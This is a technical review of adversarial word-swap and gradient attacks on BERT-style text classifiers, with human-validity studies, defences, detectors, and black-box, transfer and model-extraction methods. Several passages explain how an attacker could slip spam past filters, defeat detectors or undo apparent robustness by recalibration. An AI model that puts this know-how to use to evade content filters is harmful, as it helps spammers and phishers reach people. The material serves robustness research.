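Attack developers have often used very few human judges. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, reviewed 15 earlier attack papers and found that three had no human evaluation and that TextFooler's had two judges. The often-quoted 92% agreement on labels for TextFooler's film reviews comes from 100 texts that Jin and colleagues generated by attacking a recurrent network, not BERT. The figure from their attack on BERT, using SNLI, is lower, at 85%.

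TextFooler did worse in *AdvExpander* (2020), a paper that proposes a rival attack. Three crowd workers labelled each text from QQP, a dataset for judging whether two questions ask the same thing. Their accuracy on the texts TextFooler produced against BERT was 71.5%, mainly because of poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) used human surveys to examine two attacks, including TextFooler, and found that they often changed a text's meaning or made it look suspicious. TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler with stricter filters, preserved the meaning better and made less noticeable changes. The paper also reports that training on TextFooler's texts lowered a model's accuracy, while training on TFAdjusted's did not. This may be because more of TextFooler's texts had the wrong labels, though unnatural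 wording could have had the same effect.

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a much larger study, surveying 378 adults about nine word-swapping attacks on DistilBERT sentiment classifiers. The texts were film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant read five altered and five unaltered texts, chose a sentiment for each and said whether a computer had altered it. Participants then compared other altered texts with their originals and rated how well the meaning was preserved, from 1 to 4.

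| Attack | Participants chose the original label | Participants suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
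| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | n/a |

Participants disagreed with the labels of 28% of altered texts and 11% of unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. Dyrmishi and colleagues overstate the damage when they conclude that the attacks changed how people understood the full 28%.

Attacks differed in how well they preserved labels. Participants labelled texts from TextFooler and FGA, which find replacements with word embeddings, almost as accurately as unaltered texts. BAE and CLARE take replacements from a masked language model, which may propose antonyms, and participants' accuracy on their texts was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Participants were still less suspicious of these texts than of TextFooler's.

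This seems to conflict with CLARE's own human evaluation, in which judges preferred its texts to TextFooler's. But those judges read news items, where replacing "good" with "bad" rarely changes the topic, whereas in a short review it usually changes the correct label.

The choice of texts may have inflated participants' suspicion. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled evenly across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, so heavily altered texts were probably more common than in an attack's normal output. Participants became more suspicious as more words were changed. Their accuracy on the labels didn't depend on the number of changed words, so the sampling probably had little effect on it.

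Their results on grammar look wrong. They report that participants were less suspicious of texts with grammatical errors and found fewer errors in more heavily altered texts. Participants were asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", and both results would make sense if the analysis had mistakenly counted "yes" as meaning that the text contained errors. The mistake would also explain why CLARE had the most errors when participants saw its texts alone but added the fewest when they compared them with the originals, while BERT-Attack showed the opposite.

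A separate question about added errors doesn't have this problem. Participants who compared both versions said that 40.6% of the altered texts contained new errors. An automatic grammar checker found errors in only 17.7%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested no gradient attacks, but the small check by Hou and colleagues suggests that using gradients doesn't solve the problem. Hou and colleagues had criticised attacks such as BAE for producing invalid or ambiguous texts, citing the 2021 paper that introduced AdvGLUE. But their annotators gave the original label to only 43.5% of the texts from TextGrad, a gradient attack, and 39.75% of those from BAE. The sample was so small that this difference could easily be due to chance.

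Both figures are below 50%, so the annotators agreed with BERT's new answer more often than with the original label. If the annotators were right, most of the answers counted as errors were correct.

Multiplying TextGrad's success rate of 93.5% by 43.5% gives a rough genuine success rate of 41%. The same calculation for BAE gives 34%. These estimates assume that the sample was typical, but Hou and colleagues chose only texts on which both attacks had succeeded. The annotators also saw no unaltered reviews, so their normal error rate is unknown. If it was similar to the 11% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found, it would explain only a small part of the disagreement.

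None of the three GBDA results on AG News includes a human check of the labels. The rates of 97%, 98.63% and 70.28% measure how often the prediction changed, but it is unknown how many of those changes were genuine errors.

### Whether attackers need to go unnoticed

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers, such as spammers, may not need to hide their changes. A spammer has to get a message past the filter, but may not care if the recipient notices odd wording.

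An earlier survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), took nearly the opposite view, arguing that texts with invalid words or broken syntax are unlikely to work against a real system because people and grammar checkers easily spot them. This is reasonable if a person reviews the text before it causes harm. But nobody reviews the messages an automatic spam filter lets through, so the recipient notices the odd wording only after the message has arrived.

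The disagreement is partly about what "imperceptible" means. It could mean that readers don't notice the text was altered, which Dyrmishi and colleagues call naturalness, or that they still understand it as its author intended even if they notice the change, which they call validity. They take their definition of validity, that the text keeps its original label, from Chen and colleagues. A spammer needs validity but not naturalness, because a message that no longer advertises anything is useless even if it gets through.

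The objection therefore helps some attacks much more than others. Participants suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, but that would matter little to a spammer. They still chose the original label for 85.9% of the texts, so most of TextFooler's successes on short reviews may be real errors that an attacker could exploit. The objection does little for TextGrad, or for CLARE and BAE, whose texts kept their labels only about as often as if participants had guessed.

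An altered text can keep its original label but no longer serve the attacker's purpose. A phishing email with the wrong bank's name is still a phishing email, but it is unlikely to fool customers of the bank it was meant to imitate. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues rated the clarity of altered texts at 2.60 out of 4, compared with 3.44 for unaltered ones. A less clear scam will probably fool fewer people, although the study didn't measure this.

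Published success rates may also be too low for attackers who don't need to hide their changes. A spammer has no reason to change only 25% of the words or keep the message similar to the original. TextGrad's success rate against BERT on SST-2 roughly tripled when the limit on changed words rose from 5% to 30%. A realistic test of a spam filter would drop this limit, allow misspellings and added text, and ask people whether the message still conveys its offer.

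## Attacks on models trained to resist them

To make a classifier resist these attacks, its owner usually changes how it trains. In principle, adversarial training finds the worst permitted alteration x′ of every training text x and adjusts the model's weights θ to classify that version correctly:

minimise, over θ, the average of [largest loss(x′, y; θ) over all permitted x′]

The search inside the brackets is itself an attack. Running it for every text at every training step would take too much computation, so practical defences use substitutes that need less.

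The simplest way to train a model to resist attacks is to attack the training texts once, add the altered versions with their original labels, and train on everything. This can correct the errors that the attack exposed, but not those it missed. MixADA, a 2021 method by Si and colleagues, also trains on mixtures of two examples. It takes a weighted average of their internal vectors at one of BERT's later layers, and averages their labels with the same weights. If a mixture is 70% a positive review and 30% an attacked negative one, the model is trained to give "positive" a probability of 0.7. The mixtures are meant to cover the space between known examples, where texts altered by a new attack may fall.

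Other defences change the embeddings instead of the text. FreeLB moves the embeddings of a training text a few small steps in the direction that raises the loss, then trains on the result. This is fast because it doesn't have to find real words. However, the altered embeddings usually don't match any token, and an attacker has to replace one token with another. ASCC therefore restricts each altered embedding to a weighted average of the embeddings of a word's synonyms, and favours averages in which one synonym has most of the weight.

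### When one gradient attack fails

In 2022, Hou and colleagues attacked BERT models trained with six defences, none of which used the test attacks in training. The table shows the attacks' success rates (%) on SST-2 against an ordinary BERT and four of the defended models. TextGrad's rate against FreeLB is calculated from accuracies in their paper.

| Attack | Ordinary BERT | Attacked texts added | MixADA | FreeLB | ASCC |
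|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.84 | 81.20 | 81.56 | 71.99 | 83.46 |
| BAE | 86.62 | 85.90 | 86.90 | 79.86 | 83.46 |
| BBA | 85.96 | 90.00 | 88.37 | 83.61 | 91.69 |
| HotFlip | 56.07 | 47.11 | 49.26 | 23.84 | 61.55 |
| GBDA | 85.70 | 83.40 | 86.12 | 67.35 | 27.71 |
| TextGrad | 93.51 | at least 89 | at least 89 | 92.19 | 92.00 |

Testing the ASCC model only with GBDA would overstate how well the defence works, because a failed attack shows only that one search didn't find a damaging sentence. GBDA leaves the ordinary BERT correct on about 13% of the test texts and the ASCC model correct on about 64%. But TextGrad leaves the ASCC model correct on only 7%, compared with 6% for the ordinary one. TextFooler, which needs no gradients, also fooled the ASCC model as often as it fooled the ordinary BERT.

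Hou and colleagues don't explain why GBDA did so badly. The cause may be that GBDA gives the victim blends of token embeddings during its search. ASCC trains a model to classify blends of synonyms correctly, so the model may resist GBDA's blends but still fail on real words. That would leave the attack without useful guidance. ASCC barely affected TextGrad and HotFlip, which compute their gradients on real tokens. This explanation is conjecture, but one could test it by running GBDA at a lower temperature, which brings its blends closer to real tokens.

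TextGrad isn't a sufficient test on its own. On RTE, GBDA succeeded slightly more often than TextGrad against two of the six defended models (81.81% versus 80.12%, and 84.18% versus 82.58%), although Hou and colleagues claim that TextGrad did best in every setting. GBDA's texts were much less fluent in both cases. A safer test would count a text as resistant only if several different attacks all fail on it. Researchers already combine attacks this way for images, and Hou and colleagues suggest trying it for text.

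The RTE results are also discouraging for the defences. TextGrad fooled the ordinary BERT on 71.91% of texts, and it fooled four of the six defended models more often than that.

### The price of training on TextGrad's sentences

Hou and colleagues also used TextGrad as a defence, attacking the SST-2 training texts while training BERT on them. To save time, the attack took 5 gradient steps in training, and 20 steps with up to 10 restarts in the test. The table shows accuracy in percent. AdvGLUE is an existing collection of attacked texts, and TRADES is a training method that also penalises the model for treating an original text and its attacked version differently.

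| Training | No attack | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.14 | 6.04 | 15.98 | 12.63 | 12.47 | 30.55 |
| FreeLB | 93.52 | 7.30 | 26.19 | 14.66 | 18.84 | 27.77 |
| On TextFooler's texts | 88.16 | 16.03 | 49.70 | 20.81 | 19.82 | 54.86 |
| On TextGrad's texts | 80.40 | 50.58 | 33.94 | 27.62 | 41.13 | 53.47 |
| On TextGrad's texts, with TRADES | 81.49 | 55.91 | 35.53 | 32.02 | 39.43 | 51.38 |

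Training the model on texts generated by TextGrad raised its accuracy under TextGrad attack from 6.04% to 50.58%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 93.14% to 80.40%, almost tripling its error rate on them. Hou and colleagues consider the gain much more significant than the loss.

Whether the defended model makes fewer errors overall depends on how many texts are attacked. The defense raises accuracy by 44.54 percentage points on texts altered with TextGrad but lowers it by 12.74 points on ordinary texts, so it reduces total errors only if more than about 22% of incoming texts have been altered. For BERT-Attack, the threshold is about 46%. Few classifiers face attacks that often, although an owner might still accept the extra errors if a missed attack does far more damage than a mistake on an ordinary text.

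TextGrad training also helps against attacks that were not used in training, raising accuracy under TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE by 15 to 29 percentage points. Training on TextFooler's texts raised accuracy under TextFooler to nearly 50%, but left it between 16% and 21% under the other three attacks. On AdvGLUE, it did slightly better than TextGrad training, which Hou and colleagues attribute to the use of TextFooler in creating AdvGLUE.

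Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found an even narrower benefit from adding DeepWordBug's misspelled texts to the training data of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. On MR, a dataset of single-sentence film reviews, accuracy rose from 20.11% to 37.43% under DeepWordBug, but by only 3 to 6 points under three word-swapping attacks. On tweets labelled by emotion, the same training slightly lowered accuracy under TextFooler and PWWS.

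Wrong labels may explain part of the accuracy lost by training on TextGrad's texts. Adversarial training assumes that each attacked text keeps its original label, but human annotators gave that label to only 43.5% of the TextGrad texts they checked. If the training texts had the same problem, the model learned to call many negative reviews positive and vice versa. TextFooler's texts keep their labels more often, and training on them lowered accuracy by only 5 points.

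The same problem affects the improvement under attack. If a swap turns a positive review into a negative one, a model that still predicts "positive" counts as robust although it is wrong. Some of the rise to 50.58% may come from the model relying less on words that express sentiment. Having people check the texts on which the two models disagree would show how much.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing leaves the training texts alone and changes the target answers. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1. With K classes and a smoothing strength α, the targets become:

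- correct class: 1 − α + α/K
- every other class: α/K

Yang and colleagues mostly used α = 0.45, which gives a positive review a target of 0.775 for "positive" and 0.225 for "negative". Pushing the scores of the two classes far apart then no longer lowers the training loss, so the model becomes less confident. The method takes no more computation than ordinary training, and accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed.

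The table shows attack success rates against BERT, in percent, without and then with label smoothing.

| Attack | AG News | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 98.63 → 68.88 | 98.38 → 82.94 | 96.10 → 86.36 |
| SemAttack | 52.65 → 30.49 | 86.41 → 54.05 | 99.11 → 91.94 |
| TextFooler | 88.26 → 77.47 | 96.38 → 88.92 | 96.50 → 96.15 |
| BAE | 74.83 → 62.82 | 57.11 → 53.42 | 74.95 → 74.82 |

Label smoothing reduced the success rates of the gradient-based attacks GBDA and SemAttack more than those of TextFooler and BAE, which query the model. When Yang and colleagues tested BAE against ALBERT on SST-2, however, smoothing increased the attack's success rate from 60.15% to 65.02%. Smoothing also improved robustness less when the test texts came from a different dataset than the training texts.

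The larger effect on gradient attacks may partly reflect how their loss terms are balanced. GBDA adds a margin loss, based on the gap between class scores, to penalties for poor fluency and low similarity to the original text. An ordinary model that is 99% confident has a gap of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. A smoothed model that meets its target has a gap of ln(0.775/0.225), or about 1.2. Suppose a swap closes a tenth of the gap and adds 0.2 to the penalties. GBDA would favor this swap against the ordinary model, where it lowers the margin loss by 0.46, but not against the smoothed model, where it lowers the margin loss by only 0.12.

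In effect, the same attack is more restrained against the smoothed model. SemAttack also trades off the margin loss against the size of its changes, but TextFooler and BAE do not. An attacker could compensate by multiplying the smoothed model's scores by a constant or by weakening the penalties. Until someone tests GBDA with one of these adjustments, the fall from 98.63% to 68.88% is weak evidence that label smoothing protects a model from gradient attacks. The smaller falls for TextFooler and BAE on AG News are better evidence that label smoothing helps.

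### Gradient masking

A defence can also look effective because it makes the model's gradients too flat or too noisy to guide an attack, a problem known as gradient masking. Sentences that fool the model still exist, but the attack fails to find them.

Raina and colleagues showed that extreme miscalibration can cause this. A well-calibrated model that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time, while an extremely miscalibrated one may report nearly 100% for every text. They produced such a model without any retraining by dividing its scores by a small temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

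probability of class c = exp(score of c / T) ÷ the total of this expression over all classes

Suppose the correct class leads by 3 and deleting "wonderful" reduces its lead to 2. At T = 1, its probability falls from 0.953 to 0.881, so TextFooler can detect that the word matters. At T = 0.1, both probabilities are so close to 1 that a computer using ordinary precision may round them to exactly 1, and the word then seems to have no effect.

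Dividing every score by the same number raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on the film reviews from 17.82% to 54.35%, and BERT's from 21.01% to 45.84%. This division never changes which class comes first, so it can't make a model more robust.

Some methods of adversarial training have the same effect by accident. Raina and colleagues traced this to gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient to a fixed length before each weight update. Updates normally shrink as the loss approaches zero, but with normalisation they stay large, which probably explains why the scores keep moving apart. One affected method was DDi-AT, which researchers had developed for image classifiers.

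Recalibration exposes the illusion in three steps:

1. Using texts with known labels, the attacker finds the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit those labels.
2. The attacker divides the model's scores by this temperature and runs the attack on the recalibrated copy.
3. The attacker tries the resulting texts on the original model. They still work, because the two versions always choose the same class.

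The next table shows DeBERTa's accuracy on the film reviews under attack, in percent, before and after recalibration. PGD here means training on embeddings moved several steps along the gradient.

| Model | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no recalibration | 17.82 | 20.42 | 20.11 | 31.39 |
| Ordinary, with a small T | 54.35 → 17.82 | 59.29 → 20.45 | 65.60 → 21.64 | 37.71 → 31.39 |
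| DDi-AT | 56.54 → 18.36 | 61.07 → 23.08 | 66.73 → 22.89 | 39.18 → 31.80 |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 58.02 → 17.73 | 64.45 → 25.20 | 67.02 → 25.74 | 39.94 → 33.71 |

Recalibrating DDi-AT removed almost all of its apparent robustness, leaving it with 18.36% accuracy under attack. A transfer attack was much less effective, as TextFooler texts made against the ordinary model left DDi-AT with 52.47% accuracy. Simple recalibration failed for a model with extremely low confidence, so the attacker had to search for the temperature that made a trial attack most successful.

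The term "gradient masking" only loosely describes what this study measured. All four attacks in the table rely on the model's output probabilities. Raina and colleagues call DeepWordBug a white-box attack, but the paper that introduced it calls it black-box in its title. GBDA and TextGrad compute their loss from the raw scores, which don't flatten out near 100% confidence, so this kind of miscalibration might hinder them less.

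The results don't discredit all adversarial training. Without gradient normalisation, recalibration made almost no difference to models trained with PGD, FreeLB or ASCC, so extreme confidence is unlikely to explain GBDA's failure against ASCC. The three methods' gains on the film reviews were small, and ASCC did slightly worse there than ordinary training under TextFooler, but on AG News all three raised accuracy under TextFooler by 12 to 18 points.

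Raina and colleagues also found a defence that still worked after recalibration. They trained DeBERTa with a temperature of 200, which brings the probabilities closer together, so the model must produce scores that are further apart to reduce the loss. Compared with training at a temperature of 1, this raised accuracy from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by only one percentage point.

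A model's resistance to attack depends on how far a typical swap moves its scores relative to the gap between them. A wider gap may be harder for an attacker to cross, but width alone can't explain the resistance, because label smoothing narrows the gap and also seems to help a little.

### Detecting attacked sentences

An owner can also screen a classifier's input without changing the classifier. In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a detector called MLMD, which masks each word in turn and uses RoBERTa to propose three replacements. The classifier then labels every reconstructed text, and MLMD flags the original if the share of reconstructions that change the predicted class exceeds a threshold.

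The method works because many attacks stop as soon as the prediction changes. This leaves the text close to the boundary between two classes, where replacing one of the attacker's words often restores the original prediction. An ordinary text usually keeps its class whichever word the detector replaces.

A 43-word news item needs 43 runs of RoBERTa and 129 of the classifier. A faster version, GradMLMD, uses the classifier's gradient to find the 30% of words that most affect its loss and masks only those. This reduces the runs to 13 and 39, and the results were nearly as good in most tests.

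For each combination of classifier and dataset, Zhang and colleagues collected 500 ordinary texts and 500 texts generated with four attacks. The table shows the share of texts that MLMD misclassified when protecting BERT.

| Dataset | PWWS | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4.1% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| IMDB | 5.7% | 5.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |

These rates combine false alarms with missed attacks. The paper also gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that were attacked with the share of attacked texts that the detector flagged. In principle, one could calculate the separate error rates from the two figures, but some of the figures are inconsistent. For TextFooler on AG News, the paper reports an error rate of 1.7% and an F1 score of 0.985, but if half the test set was attacked, that error rate allows an F1 score of at most about 0.984.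 The test set may not have been evenly split, or one of the figures may be wrong.

False alarms matter more in practice than in a test where half of the texts are attacked. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary texts and misses 5% of attacked ones, and 1 text in 100 is attacked. Out of 10,000 texts, it flags 95 attacked and 495 ordinary ones, so about 84% of its warnings are false.

The attackers in these tests didn't know about the detector, and none of the four attacks uses gradients. Zhang and colleagues observe that TextFooler is relatively easy to detect because its texts stay close to the decision boundary. Yang and colleagues found that GBDA makes BERT much more confident in its wrong answers than TextFooler does, and replacing one word may therefore not undo the error. An attacker who knew about the detector could also run it on every candidate and submit only texts that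 pass.

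## Attacking a model whose internals are hidden, and what it costs

Most gradient attacks require a copy of the victim model. The owner of a spam filter or toxicity detector can withhold it by keeping the fine-tuned weights on a server and returning only the model's outputs. The attacker then needs a substitute for the missing gradients, or an attack that works without them.

### What a gradient attack needs

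To run an attack such as HotFlip, GBDA or TextGrad, the attacker needs:

- the weights of every layer, because the gradient passes backwards through all of them
- the embedding table, which holds the vectors that the attack compares or blends
- the tokenizer, which links pieces of text to rows of that table
- a loss with a gradient, which the attacker can compute from the class scores
- in many cases, a second language model that proposes replacement words or penalises clumsy ones.

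GBDA uses a second model, a language model, to score fluency, and a suitable one can be hard to find. The victim and the language model receive the same blends of tokens. A blend is a list of shares, one for each entry in the vocabulary, so entry 2,000 has to stand for the same token in both models. Against a classifier built on GPT-2, Guo and colleagues could use the public GPT-2 as the second model. BERT had no such counterpart available, because GBDA needs a model that predicts the next word and BERT predicts hidden ones. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a next-word model with BERT's tokenizer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

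Their released code includes a partner language model only for BERT, so Hou and colleagues did not run the attack against RoBERTa or ALBERT. TextGrad avoids this problem by using the public masked language model that the victim's owner started from.

Hiding the weights often hides only part of the model. If the owner fine-tuned the public BERT, the attacker already has the tokenizer, the architecture, a matching masked language model and an embedding table that fine-tuning has probably changed very little. Only the effects of fine-tuning and the final classification layer are secret. The attacker can fine-tune another copy of BERT on similar labelled texts and use it as a surrogate.

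It is less clear how well adversarial sentences made on one model work against another. Guo and colleagues made theirs on GPT-2 and tried them on other models, and Hou and colleagues tested transfer between BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Neither group reports a test between two separately fine-tuned copies of the same model, which would show how much sharing pretrained weights helps.

### Trying a surrogate's sentences on the victim

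GBDA suits transfer attacks because its table of probabilities can produce many different sentences. For each of 1,000 texts, Guo and colleagues optimised a table against GPT-2, then reused it against every victim model, trying up to 1,000 sentences per text.

| Victim | Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AG News | 95.1% | 8.8% | 107 |
| BERT | Yelp | 97.3% | 2.6% | 43 |
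| BERT | IMDB | 93.0% | 8.5% | 116 |
| ALBERT | AG News | 94.7% | 7.5% | 84 |
| ALBERT | IMDB | 93.8% | 13.1% | 157 |
| RoBERTa | AG News | 94.7% | 10.7% | 130 |
| RoBERTa | IMDB | 95.2% | 17.4% | 205 |
| XLNet | IMDB | 93.8% | 12.1% | 149 |

The averages probably include the failed attacks, each of which used all 1,000 queries. For BERT on AG News, the 8.8% of texts where the attack failed would then account for 88 of the average 107 queries, which leaves about 20 for each successful attack. The same calculation gives between 10 and 40 queries for every other row. If this is right, an attacker who gave up early on difficult texts would save most of the queries and lose few successes.

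On Yelp, sentences generated on GPT-2 fooled BERT more often than those generated with BERT's own gradients, which reduced its accuracy to 4.7%. This is probably because the transfer attack had 1,000 tries and the white-box attack had only 100. The transferred texts were also less similar to the originals than the white-box texts were, scoring 0.83 compared with 0.92 on Yelp, and 0.69 compared with 0.82 on AG News. Some of the successes may therefore be texts whose original label is no longer correct.

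Hou and colleagues found weaker transfer. In their tests on SST-2, success rates fell sharply when they tried sentences on a model that the attack had not seen, although TextGrad's sentences transferred better than most. Feedback could explain the difference between the two findings. GBDA's transfer attack keeps trying new sentences until the victim model makes a mistake, which an attacker limited to one sentence cannot do.

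*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* tested this harder case by attacking a recurrent network that classified short Yelp reviews, then giving the same altered reviews to BERT, which had 97.0% accuracy on the originals. TYC is a gradient attack from 2019, and the generator is the paper's own method.

| Attack | Fall in the recurrent network's accuracy | Fall in BERT's accuracy |
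|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 34.3 points | 5.8 points |
| TextFooler | 34.6 points | 5.3 points |
| Generator | 30.3 points | 6.9 points |
| TYC | 31.3 points | 28.3 points |

Only TYC transferred well, and its texts were mostly gibberish. It turned a review that began "i wish more business operated like this" into one that began "relly tthe smushes gazebos slobbering". A text that exploits one model's peculiarities has little effect on another, so a high transfer rate can be a sign that the text is so badly damaged that both models misclassify it. A recurrent network is also a poor stand-in for BERT, and a closer surrogate would probably have produced higher transfer rates than those in the first three rows.

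### Copying the victim through its answers

An attacker can train a surrogate that matches the victim more closely through model extraction, which involves sending the victim many ordinary texts, recording its predictions and training the surrogate on the pairs. This surrogate learns some of the victim's mistakes as well as the task, unlike one trained on correct labels, and transfer attacks rely on those shared mistakes. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* mentions a 2017 version that uses only predicted classes and calls it arguably more realistic than attacks that rely on probabilities.

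He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, applied the idea to BERT classifiers. They found that sentences designed to fool a copy transferred well to the original, even if the copy had a different architecture. Neither of the two defences they tried stopped the attacks without making the classifier less accurate.

Copying the victim model takes many queries at the start but few per attack. If a good copy takes 50,000 queries and the sentences crafted on it fool the victim at the first attempt, copying needs fewer queries overall than TextFooler after about 140 AG News items, since TextFooler needs about 357 queries per item. An attacker with only one message to get through would need far fewer queries with TextFooler. The ordinary texts used for copying also look much less suspicious than hundreds of variants of one sentence.

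### Training a model to write the attacks

Instead of searching afresh for every text, an attacker can train a generator that has learned what successful changes look like. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, trained one to imitate HotFlip's changes to letters:

1. They trained a surrogate to detect toxic comments, using a dataset of 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. The surrogate was a recurrent network that read one character at a time.
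2. They ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until the surrogate's probability for "toxic" fell below 15%.
3. They split each attack into single steps. Each step gave a training example consisting of the comment before the change, the position of the changed letter and the new letter.
4. They trained a second network, DistFlip, to predict the position and the new letter from the comment.

DistFlip changes one letter at a time and needs no gradients. Its best version changed an average of 5.05 letters to fool the surrogate, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam width of 10 and 56 for random changes. Each change took 12 milliseconds, and a whole attack took about 0.06 seconds. HotFlip took 19 times as long with a beam width of 5 and 39 times as long with a width of 10.

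This comparison leaves out the time spent on training. The best version learned from a slower variant of HotFlip that tests many swaps on the surrogate and takes 108 times as long as DistFlip, or about 6.5 seconds per comment. At that speed, attacking the 13,815 training comments one after another would take about 25 hours. The generator therefore saves computing time only for someone attacking about 14,000 texts or more. Its ability to attack a service whose weights are private is more useful.

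The generator in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* rewrites whole reviews. During training, it uses Gumbel-softmax, as GBDA does, to pass its output to the victim as near-certain word choices, so that gradients can flow from the victim back to the generator. After training, it no longer needs the victim. Early versions often left the sentiment of the review unclear. For one version, two annotators agreed that only 12% of the texts kept their original sentiment, and they could not tell the sentiment of 80%. Training the generator to aim for a narrow mistake by the victim, such as 60% "positive" and 40% "negative", instead of a confident one, together with other changes, raised the share of texts that kept their sentiment to 68%.

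The paper calls this a "grey-box" attack because the attacker needs full access to the victim model, but only while training the generator. A former employee is more likely to have had that access than an outsider. An outsider would have to train the generator on a surrogate model and rely on the attack transferring to the victim, which lowered BERT's accuracy by only about 7 points in the paper's tests.

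### Searching with only the predicted class

With hard-label access, an attacker who starts from the original text gets the same answer to nearly every query. Some attacks therefore start from a text that the victim already misclassifies. SSPAttack first swaps in enough synonyms to change the predicted class, however badly they damage the text, and then tries to undo the swaps. For example, if ten swaps turn "positive" into "negative", the attack restores one original word and queries the victim again. It keeps the original word if the answer is still "negative" and puts the synonym back if the answer returns to "positive". HQAAttack also starts from a misclassified text, but in addition to undoing swaps, it looks for better replacements.

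*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) combines existing attacks of this kind because different attacks tend to succeed on different texts. It runs three attacks in a fixed order, with a shared limit of 1,000 queries. If the first fails or changes the text too much, the second starts again from the original with the remaining queries. The attacks may change at most 10% of the words and must keep the similarity to the original at 0.9 or above.

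They chose the three attacks and their order by running an evolutionary search on a BERT classifier for film reviews, favouring chains that succeeded often and changed few words. They used the resulting chain, HQAAttack followed by VIWHard and TextHacker, unchanged against all other victims. Seven attacks give only 210 ordered chains of three, yet they describe testing every chain as impractical. Their search ran for 10 generations with 30 chains in each, which could take as many tests as trying them all.

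The table shows success rates against DistilBERT. Yahoo is a dataset of questions and answers in ten topics.

| Attack | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 44.8% | 36.8% | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| HQAAttack alone | 43.8% | 32.5% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| LimeAttack alone | 31.6% | 12.9% | 30.6% | 19.0% |
| TextHacker alone | 15.1% | 9.8% | 21.8% | 19.0% |

HQAAttack accounts for most of the successes, and the other two attacks raise the success rate by 1 to 6 percentage points. OASIS gained more over HQAAttack against some other victims. Against Qwen2.5, a large language model prompted to classify texts without fine-tuning, OASIS succeeded on 60.4% of AG News items, compared with 19.3% for HQAAttack. However, LimeAttack alone reached 53.6% against Qwen2.5, so much of this gain comes from HQAAttack's poor result on that model.

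These rates are well below TextFooler's original results. The missing probabilities may be one reason, and the limit on changed words may be another. TextFooler changed 22% of the words in an average AG News item, more than twice the 10% allowed here. The limit also rules out any change to a text of fewer than ten words, which may hold down the SST-2 result. It allows 13 changes to a Yelp review of 133 words, the average in this test.

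The similarity threshold doesn't guarantee good English. Among the texts that Chen and colleagues present as successes, one opens with "smoothly speaking" and another with "warmly found in its ability to spoof". A reader could still work out the sentiment of both, so the classifier may really have misjudged them, but they would look strange in a real review.

### Computing time and memory

Reported running times range from hundredths of a second to 20 seconds per text. They come from different computers, victim models and text lengths, so only figures from the same test can be compared directly. The DistFlip figure is calculated from its time per letter.

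| Attack | Seconds per text | Texts | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, timed by Guo and colleagues | 20 | Length not given with the figure | Not given with the figure |
| GBDA, timed by Hou and colleagues | 11.44 | SST-2, about 17 words | V100 with 16 GB |
| BBA | 9.41 | Same | Same |
| TextGrad | 3.65 | Same | Same |
| BERT-Attack | 1.69 | Same | Same |
| TextFooler | 1.03 | Same | Same |
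| TextFooler, grey-box paper | 1 | Yelp, up to 50 tokens | V100 |
| HotFlip, grey-box paper | 0.3 | Same | Same |
| Generator, grey-box paper | 0.03 | Same | Same |
| DistFlip | 0.06 | Wikipedia comments | GTX 1080 Ti |

Guo and colleagues say that GBDA's 20 seconds are similar to BERT-Attack's time. In the later test on SST-2, GBDA took almost seven times as long. Text length could explain the difference. GBDA makes 100 updates with 10 sets of blends each, so it runs 1,000 inputs forwards and backwards through the victim whether the text has 17 words or 200. TextFooler needed 166 queries for a 20-word film review and 1,134 for a 215-word IMDB review. GBDA's speed disadvantage on SST-2 should therefore shrink on long texts and may disappear.

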